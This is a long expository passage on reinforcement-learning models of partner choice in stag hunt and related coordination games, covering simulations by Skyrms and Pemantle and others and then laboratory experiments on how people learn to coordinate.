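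Pemantle and Skyrms, in *Time to absorption in discounted reinforcement models*, resolve the contradiction by showing how long the split can take. The waiting time grows exponentially in 1/x, where x is the share of old weight that agents forget each round (0.2 when the factor is 0.8).

Without discounting, a well-connected group tends to stay well connected, and learning pulls it back after small departures. To escape that pull, the agents need an unlikely run of choices long enough to replace most of their remembered weight, which takes on the order of 1/x rounds. If each round of the run has probability one half, for example, the whole run has probability of about (1/2)^(1/x). A discounted Pólya urn has no such pull toward the middle, so it locks in much sooner, after a number of rounds that grows roughly as 1/x².

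If groups split at a constant rate, the simulation results suggest an average wait of about 200,000 rounds at a factor of 0.6 and 76 million at 0.7. Extending the exponential curve to 0.8 gives roughly ten trillion.

This makes the theorem a poor guide to most real groups. *Learning to Network* cites experiments in which people's estimated discount factors ranged from 0.5 to 0.99. A group meeting in threes would probably form cliques within thousands of rounds at one end of that range, but at the other it would never do so in practice. Even a million rounds, at one a day, would take more than 2,700 years.

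### Stag hunting in threes

Pemantle and Skyrms also simulate a stag hunt for three players. A Hare player always gets 3. A Stag player gets 4 if both partners play Stag and 0 otherwise, so Stag is the better choice only if the chance that both partners will play it is above 0.75. If the partners choose independently and are equally likely to play Stag, each must play it with probability above 0.87.

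The group has six Stag players and six Hare players, who again never change their actions. A Stag player who invites two others at random has only an 18 percent chance of getting two Stag players, for an average payoff of 0.73. Yet Stag players find each other within a few dozen rounds. At a discount factor of 0.5, their chance of choosing a Hare player usually fell below half a percent within 25 rounds, and within 50 in all 1,000 runs. The same was true for factors up to 0.9. The chance fell that low within 100 rounds at 0.99 and within 200 at 0.999.

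After that, the Stag players in effect play Three's Company among themselves. They take about 100,000 rounds to form closed cliques at a factor of 0.5 and a million at 0.6, much longer than they take to find each other.

Forgetting can prevent Hare players from finding each other. A Hare player who by chance invites the same Stag player several times early on gets 3 each time, while its weights for everyone else fade. The Stag player gets nothing and never invites it back, but the Hare player has no reason to stop. At a factor of 0.5, at least one Hare player was still meeting a Stag player after 10,000 rounds in 384 of 1,000 runs. This fell to 217 runs at 0.6, 74 at 0.7, 6 at 0.8 and none at 0.9. Agents with longer memories have time to receive invitations from other Hare players before their habits become fixed.

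The stuck Hare player still earns 3 from each meeting it arranges. The other Hare players miss out on the 3 they would each have earned if it had invited them instead.

### What if hosts could refuse?

The model makes it easy for Stag players to find each other because a host accepts every visit. Kious and Tarrès (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Social Networks*, study agents who meet only if they choose each other in the same round. If the weight between two agents is w, it then grows by an average fraction proportional to

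w / (W₁ × W₂).

Strong links now grow proportionally faster than weak ones, so small differences between partners get larger. Kious and Tarrès prove that, without discounting, the stable patterns consist of pairs and stars, as long as every agent keeps meeting someone at a steady rate. They also prove that a group reaches each such pattern with positive probability, but they do not prove that it always reaches one.

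Kianercy and Galstyan reach a similar result for Q-learners who must choose each other. With three agents and no exploration, the even split that is stable in Friends II is unstable. In larger groups, the agents form stars, and small stars are more common than large ones. Enough exploration makes the evenly connected network stable.

Refusals could cancel out the advantage of Stag players. Suppose two Stag players each try to meet only a third, who accepts one of them each round. If the third divides its choices evenly, the other two each meet it half the time and earn 0.5 a round, less than the 0.75 that each member of a pair of Hare players earns. An agent therefore needs to find a Stag player who is available often enough.

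### What if hosts had limited time?

Skyrms and Pemantle acknowledge that unlimited hosting is unrealistic. In their model, a Stag player loses nothing when a Hare player visits, but in reality it might lose time it could have spent with another Stag player. This matters because Hare players are slow to stop visiting. By the estimate above, about one in eight of their visits would still be to a Stag player after 1,000 rounds.

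Unlimited hosting also allows a single agent to become a hub for a whole population. *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks* (Foley, Forber and colleagues, 2018) applies the visiting rule to agents who also learn how to act, in a game where an agent does best by acting aggressively toward a passive partner. When visitors and hosts both update their partner weights, one agent tends to become a passive host whom all the others visit.

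Foley and colleagues focus on a different version, in which only visitors update these weights, because hosts can't control who visits them. With this change, half of the sorting theorem would fail. Stag players would still find each other, since they learn from their own visits, but Hare players would no longer learn to prefer other Hare players.

Weisbuch, Kirman and Herreiner (1997), in *Market Organisation and Trading Relationships*, model buyers at the Marseille wholesale fish market, where a seller can run out of fish. Each buyer adds up its past profits from each seller, giving older profits less weight, and chooses a seller with a softmax rule. In the simplest version, sellers stock as much as they sold the day before. Loyal customers make demand easier to predict, so they are more likely to find what they want. Limited capacity can therefore strengthen a trading relationship.

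To calculate when buyers become loyal, Weisbuch and colleagues simplify the problem by assuming that sellers always have enough fish and offer equal profits. A buyer then becomes loyal to one seller if its softmax temperature is below

profit per purchase / (number of sellers × share of old profits forgotten each day).

With a profit of 1 and 20 percent forgetting, the temperature limit is 2.5 for two sellers and 1 for five. Above the limit, buyers shop around indefinitely. The change is abrupt, so buyers with slightly different temperatures can behave very differently. The same two types of buyer appeared in simulations with limited stock and changing prices, and Weisbuch and colleagues found both in the Marseille data.

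Under the softmax rule, greater forgetting makes loyalty harder to sustain because it limits how far one seller's record can exceed the others'. Even a loyal buyer keeps a small chance of trying someone else. In Friends I, by contrast, the weight of a partner the agent no longer visits fades toward zero, and any forgetting eventually leads to a single partner.

### What if meetings could do harm?

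Like the basic Roth-Erev rule, the visiting model can't handle negative payoffs, because they can make weights negative.

Skyrms and Pemantle try two other rules for games in which every meeting has a payoff of −1. In the first, for groups of three, an agent moves one unit of weight from the partner it has just visited to the other partner. In the second, it adds each loss to a "resistance" for the partner it visited, and it chooses partners with probabilities inversely proportional to their resistance. Losses therefore send an agent to the partners it has visited least, whereas rewards make it return to the same one. Under the resistance rule, agents end up visiting everyone equally often, even if they start with strong preferences. The transfer rule also keeps visits close to even most of the time if the agents' total weights are large.

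Agents who need each other's consent can also avoid harmful meetings. Kianercy and Galstyan give agents a separate payoff for being alone. If playing the game is worth less than that, the agents learn to choose partners who don't choose them back, so nobody plays. This isn't possible in the visiting model, where every agent has to visit another each round and accept whoever comes.

A softmax rule can combine gains and losses because it works with negative weights. But if the weights are running totals, an agent with a profitable partner soon becomes almost certain to choose that partner and may never try another. Skyrms and Pemantle left open whether a realistic and mathematically manageable rule could handle both rewards and losses without making agents settle on one partner this way.

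## Learning whom to meet and what to play

When agents learn both whom to visit and what to play, which they learn first strongly affects the outcome. A Stag player who soon finds other Stag players has a reason to keep playing Stag, but one who doesn't may learn to play Hare before finding them.

### Copying the more successful action

Skyrms and Pemantle first add imitation to the visiting model. Agents still learn whom to visit from their own payoffs, but in each round every agent has a small chance of switching to whichever action did better across the group in the previous round. Each simulation lasted 1,000 rounds, and all initial partner weights were 1.

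| Chance of revising per round | Runs ending all Stag | Runs ending all Hare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22% | 78% |
| 0.01 | 71% | 29% |

Once everyone plays the same action, there is no other action left to copy, so the outcome is permanent.

The revision rate matters because Stag players need time to find each other. In a group with five players of each type, Hare does better at first. On the average path, ignoring imitation, a Stag player's chance of visiting a Hare player falls below 0.25 after about nine rounds, and its own visits then start to earn more than 0.75 on average. With a revision probability of 0.1, an agent has a 61 percent chance of revising at least once in those nine rounds, when Hare is usually the better action to copy. With a probability of 0.01, the chance is only 9 percent, so most Stag players are still playing Stag when it starts to do better, and imitation converts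 the Hare players instead of eliminating the Stag players.

An agent that switches to Stag keeps the partner weights it earned with Hare. At first it often visits Hare players and gets nothing, which lowers the average payoff for Stag. Slow revision helps too, because it gives new Stag players time to change partners before many others switch to Stag.

Skyrms and Pemantle also tried initial partner weights of 1,000. Under 1 percent of runs then ended with every agent playing Stag, at either revision rate. A payoff of 1 barely changes a weight of 1,000, so learning that took nine rounds with smaller weights would take about 8,800, far more than the simulation ran. The agents were in effect meeting at random throughout, and Hare almost always did better.

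In *Learning to Network*, Skyrms and Pemantle point out that forgetting (discounting old partner weights) only makes Stag players find each other faster, so it doesn't reverse the result.

Imitation requires more information than payoff-based learning, however, because an agent has to know what others play and how much they earn. With that information, a Hare player can copy a Stag player it has never met.

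### Double reinforcement

A stricter test is to have agents learn both things from their own payoffs. Skyrms and Pemantle call this double reinforcement. Each agent has one set of weights for partners and another for actions, and a round goes as follows:

1. Each agent picks another agent to visit, as in the visiting model.
2. The visitor and the host each choose Stag or Hare, with a probability equal to that action's share of their action weights.
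3. Each adds its payoff to its weight for the other agent and also to its weight for the action it just played.

Suppose agents A and B belong to a group of ten, and all their weights start at 1. The chance that A visits B and both play Stag is 1/9 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 0.028. If this happens, each adds 1 to its weight for Stag, so each agent's chance of playing Stag rises from 0.5 to 0.667. A's weight for B also rises to 2, out of a total of 10, so its chance of visiting B again rises from 0.111 to 0.2. The chance of the same event in the next round is therefore 0.2 × 0.667 × 0.667, or 0.089, more than three times the original chance. If the agents had changed only their action weights or only their partner weights, it would have been about 0.05.

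The size of the initial partner weights determines how quickly agents learn whom to visit. This table shows the chances after two agents play Stag together once, with action weights starting at 1 in every row.

| Initial weight for each partner | Chance that A visits B next | Chance that A visits B and both play Stag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.927 | 0.412 |
| 0.1 | 0.579 | 0.257 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.089 |
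| 10 | 0.121 | 0.054 |

Playing Hare also strengthens partner weights. If A visits B and plays Hare, A adds 0.75 to its weight for B, whatever B played. With initial partner weights of 0.01, A's chance of visiting B again is then 0.905. Returning to B doesn't raise A's payoff, because Hare yields 0.75 with any partner. Fast partner learning can, however, raise the average payoff from Stag from about 0.5 to nearly 1.

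The partner weights record how much an agent has earned with each partner, but not which action the agent was playing. An agent that has often played Hare with the same partner will therefore tend to visit that partner even in a round when it plays Stag, although the partner may never play Stag.

### What the simulations found

Skyrms and Pemantle tested double reinforcement in a group of ten agents. Two were confirmed Stag players, with a weight of 100 for Stag and 1 for Hare. Two were confirmed Hare players, with the opposite weights, and the other six had a weight of 1 for each action. No agent could start with a weight of zero for Hare, which would make it certain to play Stag, because a zero weight would be permanent. Skyrms and Pemantle ran 10,000 trials of 1,000,000 rounds for each setting, with initial partner weights between 0.001 and 10.

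Small initial partner weights, which make partner learning fast compared with action learning, favored Stag, while large ones favored Hare. Relatively fast partner learning also favored Stag in the imitation model.

The size of the effect is less clear because the paper presents the percentages only in a graph. The graph's axis runs from 0 to 50 percent, so neither outcome seems to have occurred in more than half of the trials at any setting. Wherever one outcome was more common than the other, some trials must have ended with neither all Stag nor all Hare.

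The group may remain mixed because a confirmed Hare player takes too long to convert. In the best case for converting it, its partners always play Stag. Both of its actions then succeed every time, so the weight for Stag grows, relative to its size, only a third faster than the weight for Hare. On average, the two become equal only when each has reached 100⁴, or 100 million, which would take more than 200 million games. An agent in this group plays about two games a round, so it has time for only about two million. The chance that unusual early luck brings it to even odds in that time is only about 1 percent.

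Stag players convert to Hare much faster than Hare players convert to Stag. If a confirmed Stag player's partners always play Hare, playing Stag adds nothing to its weight for Stag, while its weight for Hare grows each time it plays Hare. After about 750 games, it is equally likely to play either.

By this estimate, the rule as described should rarely produce a trial in which every agent becomes more likely to play Stag than Hare. The paper gives no criterion for counting a trial as all Stag, so its graph is better evidence that fast partner learning promotes Stag than of how often it leads every agent to play Stag.

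### Sorting can protect Hare too

Once players have sorted so that Stag players meet Stag players and Hare players meet Hare players, imitation leads Hare players to start switching, because they can see that Stag players now earn more. Under double reinforcement, a Hare player who meets only other Hare players has no way to find this out. It earns 0.75 every time, and if it tries Stag with one of its usual partners, it gets 0. Partner learning helps Stag players avoid Hare players, but it also removes the partners with whom a Hare player could have learned to play Stag.

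Signaling games show a similar effect when no convention is better than another. In these games, a sender and a receiver both do well if the receiver interprets the sender's signal correctly, and more than one code works. *Spontaneous emergence of groups and signaling diversity in dynamic networks* (2022) notes that in traditional evolutionary models, large populations whose members meet at random always end up with a single code. When the paper's agents learned both whom to meet and how to signal by reinforcement, they formed groups with different strategies, and these groups almost stopped meeting each other.

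Faster partner learning can make it easier for a group to reach a good match but harder for the whole population to agree. This does little harm in a signaling game, because each group has a code that works. In Stag and Hare, however, the Hare players miss out on the extra 0.25 they could have earned.

### Q-learners who choose both at once

In *Replicator Dynamics of Co-Evolving Networks*, Galstyan, Kianercy and Allahverdyan (2011) derived equations for agents who adapt their choice of partners and their actions at the same time. Kianercy and Galstyan later used these equations to study Q-learners who play only if they choose each other.

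In principle, each agent could keep a separate Q-value for every combination of partner and action, which would remove the blind spot in double reinforcement. To simplify the equations, Kianercy and Galstyan assume that an agent's choice of action doesn't depend on its partner. For two partners, call the chance that the agent and a given partner choose each other their link, L. If p is the agent's chance of playing Stag, T is the exploration rate, and q₁ and q₂ are the partners' chances of playing Stag, then in Stag and Hare

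rate of change of ln(p / (1 − p)) = L₁(q₁ − 0.75) + L₂(q₂ − 0.75) − T × ln(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose one partner always plays Stag and the other always plays Hare. Without exploration, the right-hand side is 0.25L₁ − 0.75L₂. The agent learns to play Stag only if its link to the Stag player is more than three times as strong as its link to the Hare player. The 0.75 threshold still applies, but the agent can now cross it by changing its links.

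The links change according to a similar equation. An agent becomes more likely to choose a partner if the expected payoff from playing with that partner, multiplied by the chance that the partner chooses the agent back, is above its average payoff.

Kianercy and Galstyan find that when agents don't explore, those in every stable network settle on a single action, which can be either Stag or Hare. Learning whom to meet and what to play at the same time therefore doesn't guarantee that agents coordinate on Stag, the better outcome.

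Exploration can remove one of these outcomes. In one example with three agents, two agents who meet each get 6 if both play Stag and 2 if both play Hare. If they choose differently, the one playing Hare gets 3 and the one playing Stag gets 0. When the agents are evenly connected and the exploration rate is above 0.36, the only remaining pattern of play is one in which they nearly always play Stag. But Stag is risk-dominant in this game, since it is the better choice against any partner who plays it more than 40 percent of the time.

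Applying their equations to Stag and Hare gives a less favorable result. In an evenly connected group of three, the pattern of play near Stag disappears when the exploration rate exceeds about 0.035. If an agent alone gets a payoff of zero, the evenly connected network becomes stable only above about 0.16, and at that rate the agents play Stag just 12 percent of the time. Three agents can therefore keep playing Stag only if exploration is low and the network is uneven.

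Kianercy and Galstyan acknowledge that people don't always act the same way with everyone, but they doubt that people learn a separate strategy for each partner, because this would be too much to keep track of. They suggest that an agent might have a few strategies for different types of partner. With just two strategies, the Stag player at the end of a row could play Stag with one neighbor and Hare with the other, without having to leave either.

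### When Hare players want Stag partners

A Hare player in Stag and Hare gains nothing by finding a Stag player, but in many related games it would gain from finding one, and partner learning then produces a different network.

Riedl and Smead (2026), in *Strategic Origins of Network Structure*, study the extreme case in which agents can easily change partners but never change their actions. They prove that with two types of agent, four networks are possible as long as each type has a unique best type of partner. If each type earns most with its own type, the agents form separate groups. If each earns most with the other type, links run between the groups. If both earn most with the same type, agents of that type become a core that everyone tries to visit, and either type can be that core.

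In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a defector gets 3 from a cooperator and only 1 from another defector. Both types therefore prefer cooperators, who become the core. Cooperators still earn more from their own visits than defectors do, 4 compared with 3, but the gap is narrower than if defectors visited each other. Stag and Hare lies on a boundary of this classification because Hare players have no best partner. In the visiting model, Hare players end up together only because they also learn as hosts.

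Riedl and Smead argue that countries resemble their fixed types, since a country can change trading partners more easily than it can become a major trading power. They estimated payoffs from annual trade networks between 1994 and 2024 and used them to predict the next year's links. The error was 4.8 percent smaller than that of a forecast that assumed the existing pattern would continue. When they also predicted changes in countries' positions with replicator dynamics, the predicted shifts in trade did not correlate with the actual ones. These results are consistent with partners changing faster than positions, but the evidence is modest. The main forecasts took the share of countries in each position from the network of the year being predicted, and the payoffs were estimated from the links themselves.

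Most recent learning models of partner choice study the prisoner's dilemma, where defectors have an even stronger reason to seek out cooperators. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) gave each Q-learner one neural network for choosing a partner and another for choosing an action. Agents could see what every potential partner had done in its last game. When paired at random, they learned to defect and kept defecting. When they could choose partners, they also defected at first, then learned to find and exploit cooperators. Exploitation declined only as more agents learned to copy a partner's last action. After about 15,000 episodes, most agents cooperated. Stag and Hare has no equivalent to this stage of exploitation, because a Hare player cannot exploit a Stag player.

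*The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) also trains separate networks to choose opponents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) instead fix the rule for changing partners, so agents learn only their actions. Under one of their rules, two agents stay together if both cooperate, and otherwise the learner draws a new partner at random.

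They prove that this rule can increase cooperation only if agents differ enough in how often they cooperate. In an episode of two rounds, the condition is

b × variance > 2c,

where b is what an agent gains when its partner cooperates, c is the cost of cooperating, and the variance is that of the agents' chances of cooperating. If all agents cooperate equally often, a new partner is no better than the old one. The confirmed Stag players in the double-reinforcement simulations provide this kind of variation from the start.

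The effect of the same rule is easy to calculate for Stag and Hare. Suppose one agent in five always plays Stag and the rest always play Hare. A Stag player keeps its partner if both played Stag and otherwise draws a new one, so its chance of having a Stag partner in round n is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. This chance rises from 0.2 in the first round to 0.89 in the tenth. Over 15 rounds, a Stag player earns 11.1 on average and a Hare player earns 11.25. Over 16 rounds, a Stag player earns 12.1 and a Hare player earns 12. A minority of Stag players can therefore do better than the majority without remembering individual partners, if they have enough rounds to search and can stay with a good partner.

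Making it easier to change partners doesn't always increase cooperation. *Q-Learning-Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks* (2025) simulates agents who learn when to cut a tie. Cooperation was high at most rewiring frequencies but dipped at one, and other learning mechanisms showed a similar dip. In *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks*, agents who learned faster whom to meet sorted themselves sooner, but at some payoffs spite also became the most common strategy sooner, as spiteful agents learned to find the social ones.

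### When the good outcome is to choose different actions

In a conflict game, two agents do best when they are not both aggressive. In the example Foley and colleagues use, an aggressive agent who meets a passive one gets a payoff of 1, and the passive agent gets 0.2. Two passive agents get 0.6 each, and two aggressive agents get 0 each.

Agents who keep separate action weights for visiting and hosting can solve this problem with a convention. Either hosts are aggressive and visitors passive, like owners defending their territory, or hosts give way to visitors. When visits were random and the payoffs symmetrical, the simulated agents reached each convention about equally often. When agents also learned whom to visit, hosts usually gave way. The agents used the Roth-Erev rule with 1 percent forgetting and 1 percent random choices, and the result was similar for populations of 20 to 2,000.

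Partner learning breaks the tie because visitors return to hosts who give way. These hosts then get more practice at being passive, which attracts more visitors. If two popular hosts start visiting each other, each can learn to be aggressive as a visitor while remaining passive as a host. The rest of the population then learns the same convention. The effect was strong enough that hosts often gave way even when the payoffs moderately favored defending territory.

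The relative speed of partner and action learning mattered less here than in the stag hunt. Without random choices, fast partner learning tended to leave the population organized around a few passive hosts. With random choices, most populations reached the convention of giving way to guests, although less often when partner learning was slow.

This difference makes sense because an agent in a conflict game has a good reply to either kind of partner, so it can adapt to whomever it meets. A Stag player, however, earns nothing until it meets another Stag player, and if it learns to play Hare before then, it may stop looking for one.

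### The objection from equilibrium analysis

All these results depend on how agents learn. A classical game theorist could instead treat a group of ten agents as playing one large game, in which each agent chooses whom to visit and which action to play. The theorist would then look for that game's Nash equilibria.

Skyrms and Pemantle raise this objection themselves. They find two classes of equilibria without random choice: everyone plays Stag, or everyone plays Hare. None of these equilibria is strict, because an agent can visit someone else for the same payoff. Partner choice looks unimportant because both classes allow any pattern of visits.

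They reply that equilibrium analysis leaves out how the group reaches an equilibrium. The imitation model supports this well, because lowering the revision rate reverses the usual outcome without changing the payoffs or the equilibria.

The objection also fails on its own terms if hosts' payoffs count, as they do in the learning models. Suppose the group has divided into pairs who visit only each other, with some pairs playing Stag and others Hare. A member of a Hare pair earns 1.5 in total, 0.75 from its visit and 0.75 as a host. If it switched to Stag and visited a Stag player, it would earn 1 from the visit but nothing from hosting its old partner. A member of a Stag pair earns 2 and would get only 1.5 by switching to Hare. Nobody gains by switching alone, so this mixed state is an equilibrium too. But if nobody visited one of the Hare players, it would earn only 0.75 and would do better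 by joining the Stag players. Whether a mixture of Stag and Hare can be an equilibrium therefore depends on who visits whom.

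## How people learn in coordination games

Different groups of people playing the same coordination game often settle on different actions within a few rounds, as simulated learners do. But most experimenters show their subjects the payoff table and tell them something about what others chose. Subjects can therefore use information that a payoff-based learner lacks, and many of their choices are hard to explain unless they use it.

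### Large groups and pairs

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, asked students to choose an effort from 1 to 7. In each round, a subject earned

$0.60 + $0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − $0.10 × (own effort).

Each subject earned $1.30 if everyone chose effort 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose effort 1. A subject who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. If subjects could choose only these two efforts, the game would be a stag hunt in which choosing 1 always earns $0.70.

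After each round, the experimenters announced the lowest effort. Crawford (1991) summarizes what happened in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*.

| Group | Cost per unit of effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 people | $0.10 | 72% reached effort 1 within 10 rounds |
| The same people | None | 84% began at effort 7, and 96% reached it by round 5 |
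| The same people again | $0.10 | 84% reached effort 1 within 5 rounds |
| Changing pairs | $0.10 | No clear trend |
| Fixed pairs | $0.10 | 90% reached effort 7 within 7 rounds |

The threshold explains much of the difference between pairs and large groups. In a pair, effort 7 is a better choice than effort 1 if the partner chooses 7 with a probability above one half. In a group of 15, the probability that all 14 others choose 7 must be above one half. If they choose independently, each must choose 7 with a probability above 0.95. Almost any learning rule would therefore lead a large group to low effort.

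The speed of the fall is harder to explain with the basic Roth-Erev rule. Suppose a learner starts with a propensity of 1 for each of the seven efforts. Even if it chose effort 1 in each of the first nine rounds, it would have only a 55 percent chance of choosing it in the tenth. If it chose effort 4 while someone else chose 1, it would earn $0.40 and become more likely to choose 4 again. Smaller starting propensities would speed up learning, but they would also make the learner more likely to repeat whatever effort it tried first. The subjects could instead use the payoff table to work out that a lower effort would have paid more.

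The behavior of the fixed pairs is hard to explain with any rule that carries old propensities into a new game. These subjects had just played in large groups where most people ended at effort 1, yet nearly all of them climbed to 7 with a single partner. Crawford thinks most subjects used past rounds mainly to predict what others would do, but those in fixed pairs also tried to influence their partner.

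### The same game with different outcomes

Several experimenters have used games very close to Stag and Hare. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled eight stag-hunt experiments with 970 subjects, who changed partners between rounds. In three of these experiments, a total of 110 subjects played Stag and Hare with rescaled payoffs. Stag was chosen by 60 percent of them in the first round and 56 percent in the eighth.

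These averages combine very different sessions. By the eighth round, the share of subjects choosing Stag ranged from 0 to 100 percent across sessions. The average path from 60 percent Stag leads to Hare, but each session had only 10 or 20 subjects, so chance in the early rounds could lead some sessions to Stag instead.

Subjects' choices can differ between games with the same threshold. Two other games in the pooled data have a threshold of 0.75 but different payoffs, and by the eighth round only 20 percent of subjects chose Stag in one and none did in the other. Across all the games, Stag was more common where the threshold was lower. In the two games where Stag was risk-dominant, at least 96 percent chose it by the eighth round. Where Hare was risk-dominant, the share choosing Stag ranged from 0 to 90 percent.

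Differences in how often the same two people met may explain part of this range. Among games with a threshold of 0.8, Dal Bó and colleagues found that people chose Stag more in experiments where a pair could expect to meet more often. The setting also mattered. When subjects in their new experiment played sixteen stag hunts at once in every round, fewer chose Stag at intermediate thresholds than in the earlier experiments.

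A second effort experiment by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, which Crawford also describes, shows the influence of early rounds more clearly. Subjects played in groups of nine and earned more if their effort was close to the group's median and if the median was high. The first median differed from group to group, and with a few minor exceptions, each group converged within 5 or 10 rounds on the equilibrium indicated by its first median.

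The economist Omar Al-Ubaydli offers an explanation for this other than lock-in. A group of cautious people may choose low effort in every round because they remain cautious, even if the first round has no influence on the later ones. People do seem to differ in lasting ways. *Coordination and Cooperation* reports that subjects who choose Stag in a simple stag hunt are also more likely to cooperate in indefinitely repeated games.

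However, risk aversion may not be the trait responsible. In three of the experiments that Dal Bó and colleagues pooled, researchers paid subjects in lottery tickets, a method meant to make people risk-neutral, and this had no consistent effect on how often they chose Stag. Other traits could matter, such as how much a person trusts strangers to choose Stag.

### When choosing well matters more

Under most learning rules, agents shift toward the better-paying action faster when it pays much more than the other. Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001), in *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, tested this with three games that share a threshold of 0.8. In each game, 64 subjects played 75 rounds in groups of eight, with random partners. Joint Stag paid 45 and playing Stag alone paid 0 in all three games, but the payoffs from Hare differed. In the table,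 p is the chance that the partner plays Stag.

| Hare against Stag | Joint Hare | Payoff advantage of Stag | Chose Stag in round 1 | Chose Stag in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 40 | 50 × (p − 0.8) | 53% | 31% |
| 40 | 20 | 25 × (p − 0.8) | 70% | 55% |
| 42 | 12 | 15 × (p − 0.8) | 75% | 71% |

The percentages come from the data that Dal Bó and colleagues pooled. The last row also includes 64 subjects from a later experiment with equivalent payoffs.

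Hare had the higher average payoff in all three games because fewer than 80 percent of subjects chose Stag. Subjects moved to Hare fastest where its advantage was largest, which the Roth-Erev rule also predicts. At that 80 percent threshold, both actions pay 36 on average in every game, so payoff totals grow at about the same speed in all three, and the payoff difference determines how fast the probabilities change.

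But choices differed in the first round, before anyone had learned anything. The games also differ in how safe Hare is. Its two payoffs are 5 apart in the first game and 30 apart in the last, while Stag's are always 45 apart.

*Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* separates the effect of relative risk from the effect of the incentive to choose the better action, meaning the size of the payoff difference between the two actions. When the experimenters made Hare safer relative to Stag without changing this incentive, many more subjects chose Hare. When they raised the incentive and kept the relative risk constant, the overall share choosing each action did not change, but subjects chose the better reply more often and responded more to what had happened before. The incentive thus affects how people learn, while relative risk seems to explain much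 of the difference in what they choose.

The effort game gives similar evidence. In *An Experimental Study of Costly Coordination*, subjects with random partners chose lower efforts when effort cost more. The change in cost altered neither the equilibria nor the predictions of models in which people imitate others or always choose the best reply. A model with random errors fitted the later rounds better. In such models, as under the softmax rule, people make a mistake less often when it lowers their payoff more.

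Learning rules also need starting propensities, and research on what makes people choose Stag can help set them. In *Coordination in stag hunt games*, Silva (2024) uses data from ten experiments to test whether people compare how much Stag's high payoff stands out with how much the difference in risk stands out. This comparison, together with individual preferences, predicted choices better than the other criteria he tested. In *To Catch a Stag*, Jagau (2024) finds from a new experiment that payoff dominance and risk dominance independently affect choices.

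Thinking time also affects what people choose. Belloc, Bilancini and colleagues found in *Intuition and Deliberation in the Stag Hunt Game* that 62.85 percent of subjects chose Stag under time pressure, compared with 52.32 percent without a time limit. None of the basic learning rules includes thinking time, although differences in starting propensities could reproduce the result.

### A stag hunt with hidden payoffs

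The experiment in *Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* comes closer to the conditions of payoff-based learning, because its subjects did not know the payoffs at the start. 45 pairs played 5,186 rounds, with at least 100 rounds in each session. Each player moved a mouse across a screen toward one of two reward areas. The payoffs were like those in Stag and Hare, except that the payoff for joint Stag was four times that for Hare. Each step also used some energy.

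The researchers recorded the first moment in each round when both players had selected a direction. Both had chosen Stag in 56 percent of rounds and Hare in 27 percent, and they had split in 17 percent. Players chose Stag about 65 percent of the time. Independent choices at that rate would have matched in 54 percent of rounds, but the players matched in 83 percent.

The paper compares the 56 percent with its simulation, in which about half of the pairs of fast learners ended on Stag. But the experimental figure is a share of rounds, while the simulated one is a share of pairs. The experimental total would be 56 percent if 25 pairs always played Stag together and 20 never did, or if every pair did so a little more than half the time. The pooled totals also don't show whether players matched more often in later rounds.

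A larger difference is that the players could see each other move. A player who saw their partner heading for Stag could follow with much less risk than an agent that must choose without seeing its partner's move. Players usually reached a joint choice quickly, after a third of a second on average, but even small corrections could turn a mismatch into a match. The paper acknowledges that the learning model leaves this out. Stag was also risk-dominant at these payoffs. The result is therefore weak evidence about how people would learn to play Stag and Hare.

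### Reinforcement or beliefs

People could reach the same match by reinforcing successful actions or by predicting what their partners will do. Asking people for their predictions is one way to tell these accounts apart. *One Step at a Time* (2020) asked 24 subjects at Xiamen University to state, in each period, what they expected the others in their group to do. This was a small addition to a larger experiment on whether groups coordinate better if they build up gradually. The 480 observations gave what the paper calls suggestive evidence that people update their beliefs and act on them.

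The sample is small. Asking people for a prediction may also make them think about predictions more, so the researchers left the question out of their main experiment. Beliefs and reinforcement are hard to separate in a stag hunt, since a partner's choice of Stag both makes Stag successful and gives the player a reason to expect the partner to choose it again.

In EWA, the weight on foregone payoffs, δ, directly measures the mixture of reinforcement and belief learning. Camerer and Ho fitted the model to part of three experimental datasets and tested its predictions on the rest. Their estimates of δ were generally around 0.5, halfway between the values for pure reinforcement and pure belief learning. The tests usually rejected both extremes, although belief models did better in some games where one player's gain was the other's loss.

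In Stag and Hare, a δ of 0.5 is too low for an agent playing Hare to follow a partner who has switched to Stag. But the estimates come from other games, and people might pay more attention to a missed payoff when they know that one successful switch would benefit both players for many rounds.

### Taking turns

Repeated play also allows patterns that neither reinforcement nor belief learning over single actions can explain. *Learning Strategies* (Hanaki, Sethi and colleagues, 2002) describes a comparison by Arifovic, McKelvey and Pevnitskaya of several learning models with human play. In each game, 24 fixed pairs of people played for 50 rounds, knowing the payoffs and seeing each other's choices. The models included reinforcement learning, belief learning and EWA, with parameter values from earlier studies.

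The largest discrepancy was in a battle of the sexes. The players could match in two ways, each paying 18 to a different player and 6 to the other. If they didn't match, both earned 3. Most human pairs averaged close to 12 each, so they must have taken turns between the two matches. Belief learners instead settled on one match, which left one player with 18 and the other with 6. Reinforcement learners ended up scattered among the equilibria.

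Taking turns requires a player who has just earned 18 to choose the other action in the next round, but a reinforcement learner becomes more likely to repeat the action that earned 18. Its choice probabilities also depend on accumulated payoffs, not on whose turn it is. If two agents choose independently with fixed probabilities and earn equal average payoffs, each averages at most 7.5, because they mismatch at least half the time.

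People also did better than the models in a prisoner's dilemma that paid each player 8 for joint cooperation and 2 for joint defection. More than half of the pairs averaged close to 8, while belief learners went straight to joint defection because defecting is strictly dominant. This result is a weaker objection to reinforcement learning as a whole, because Bush-Mosteller agents with suitable aspiration levels can also settle on cooperation, although aspirations do not make them take turns.

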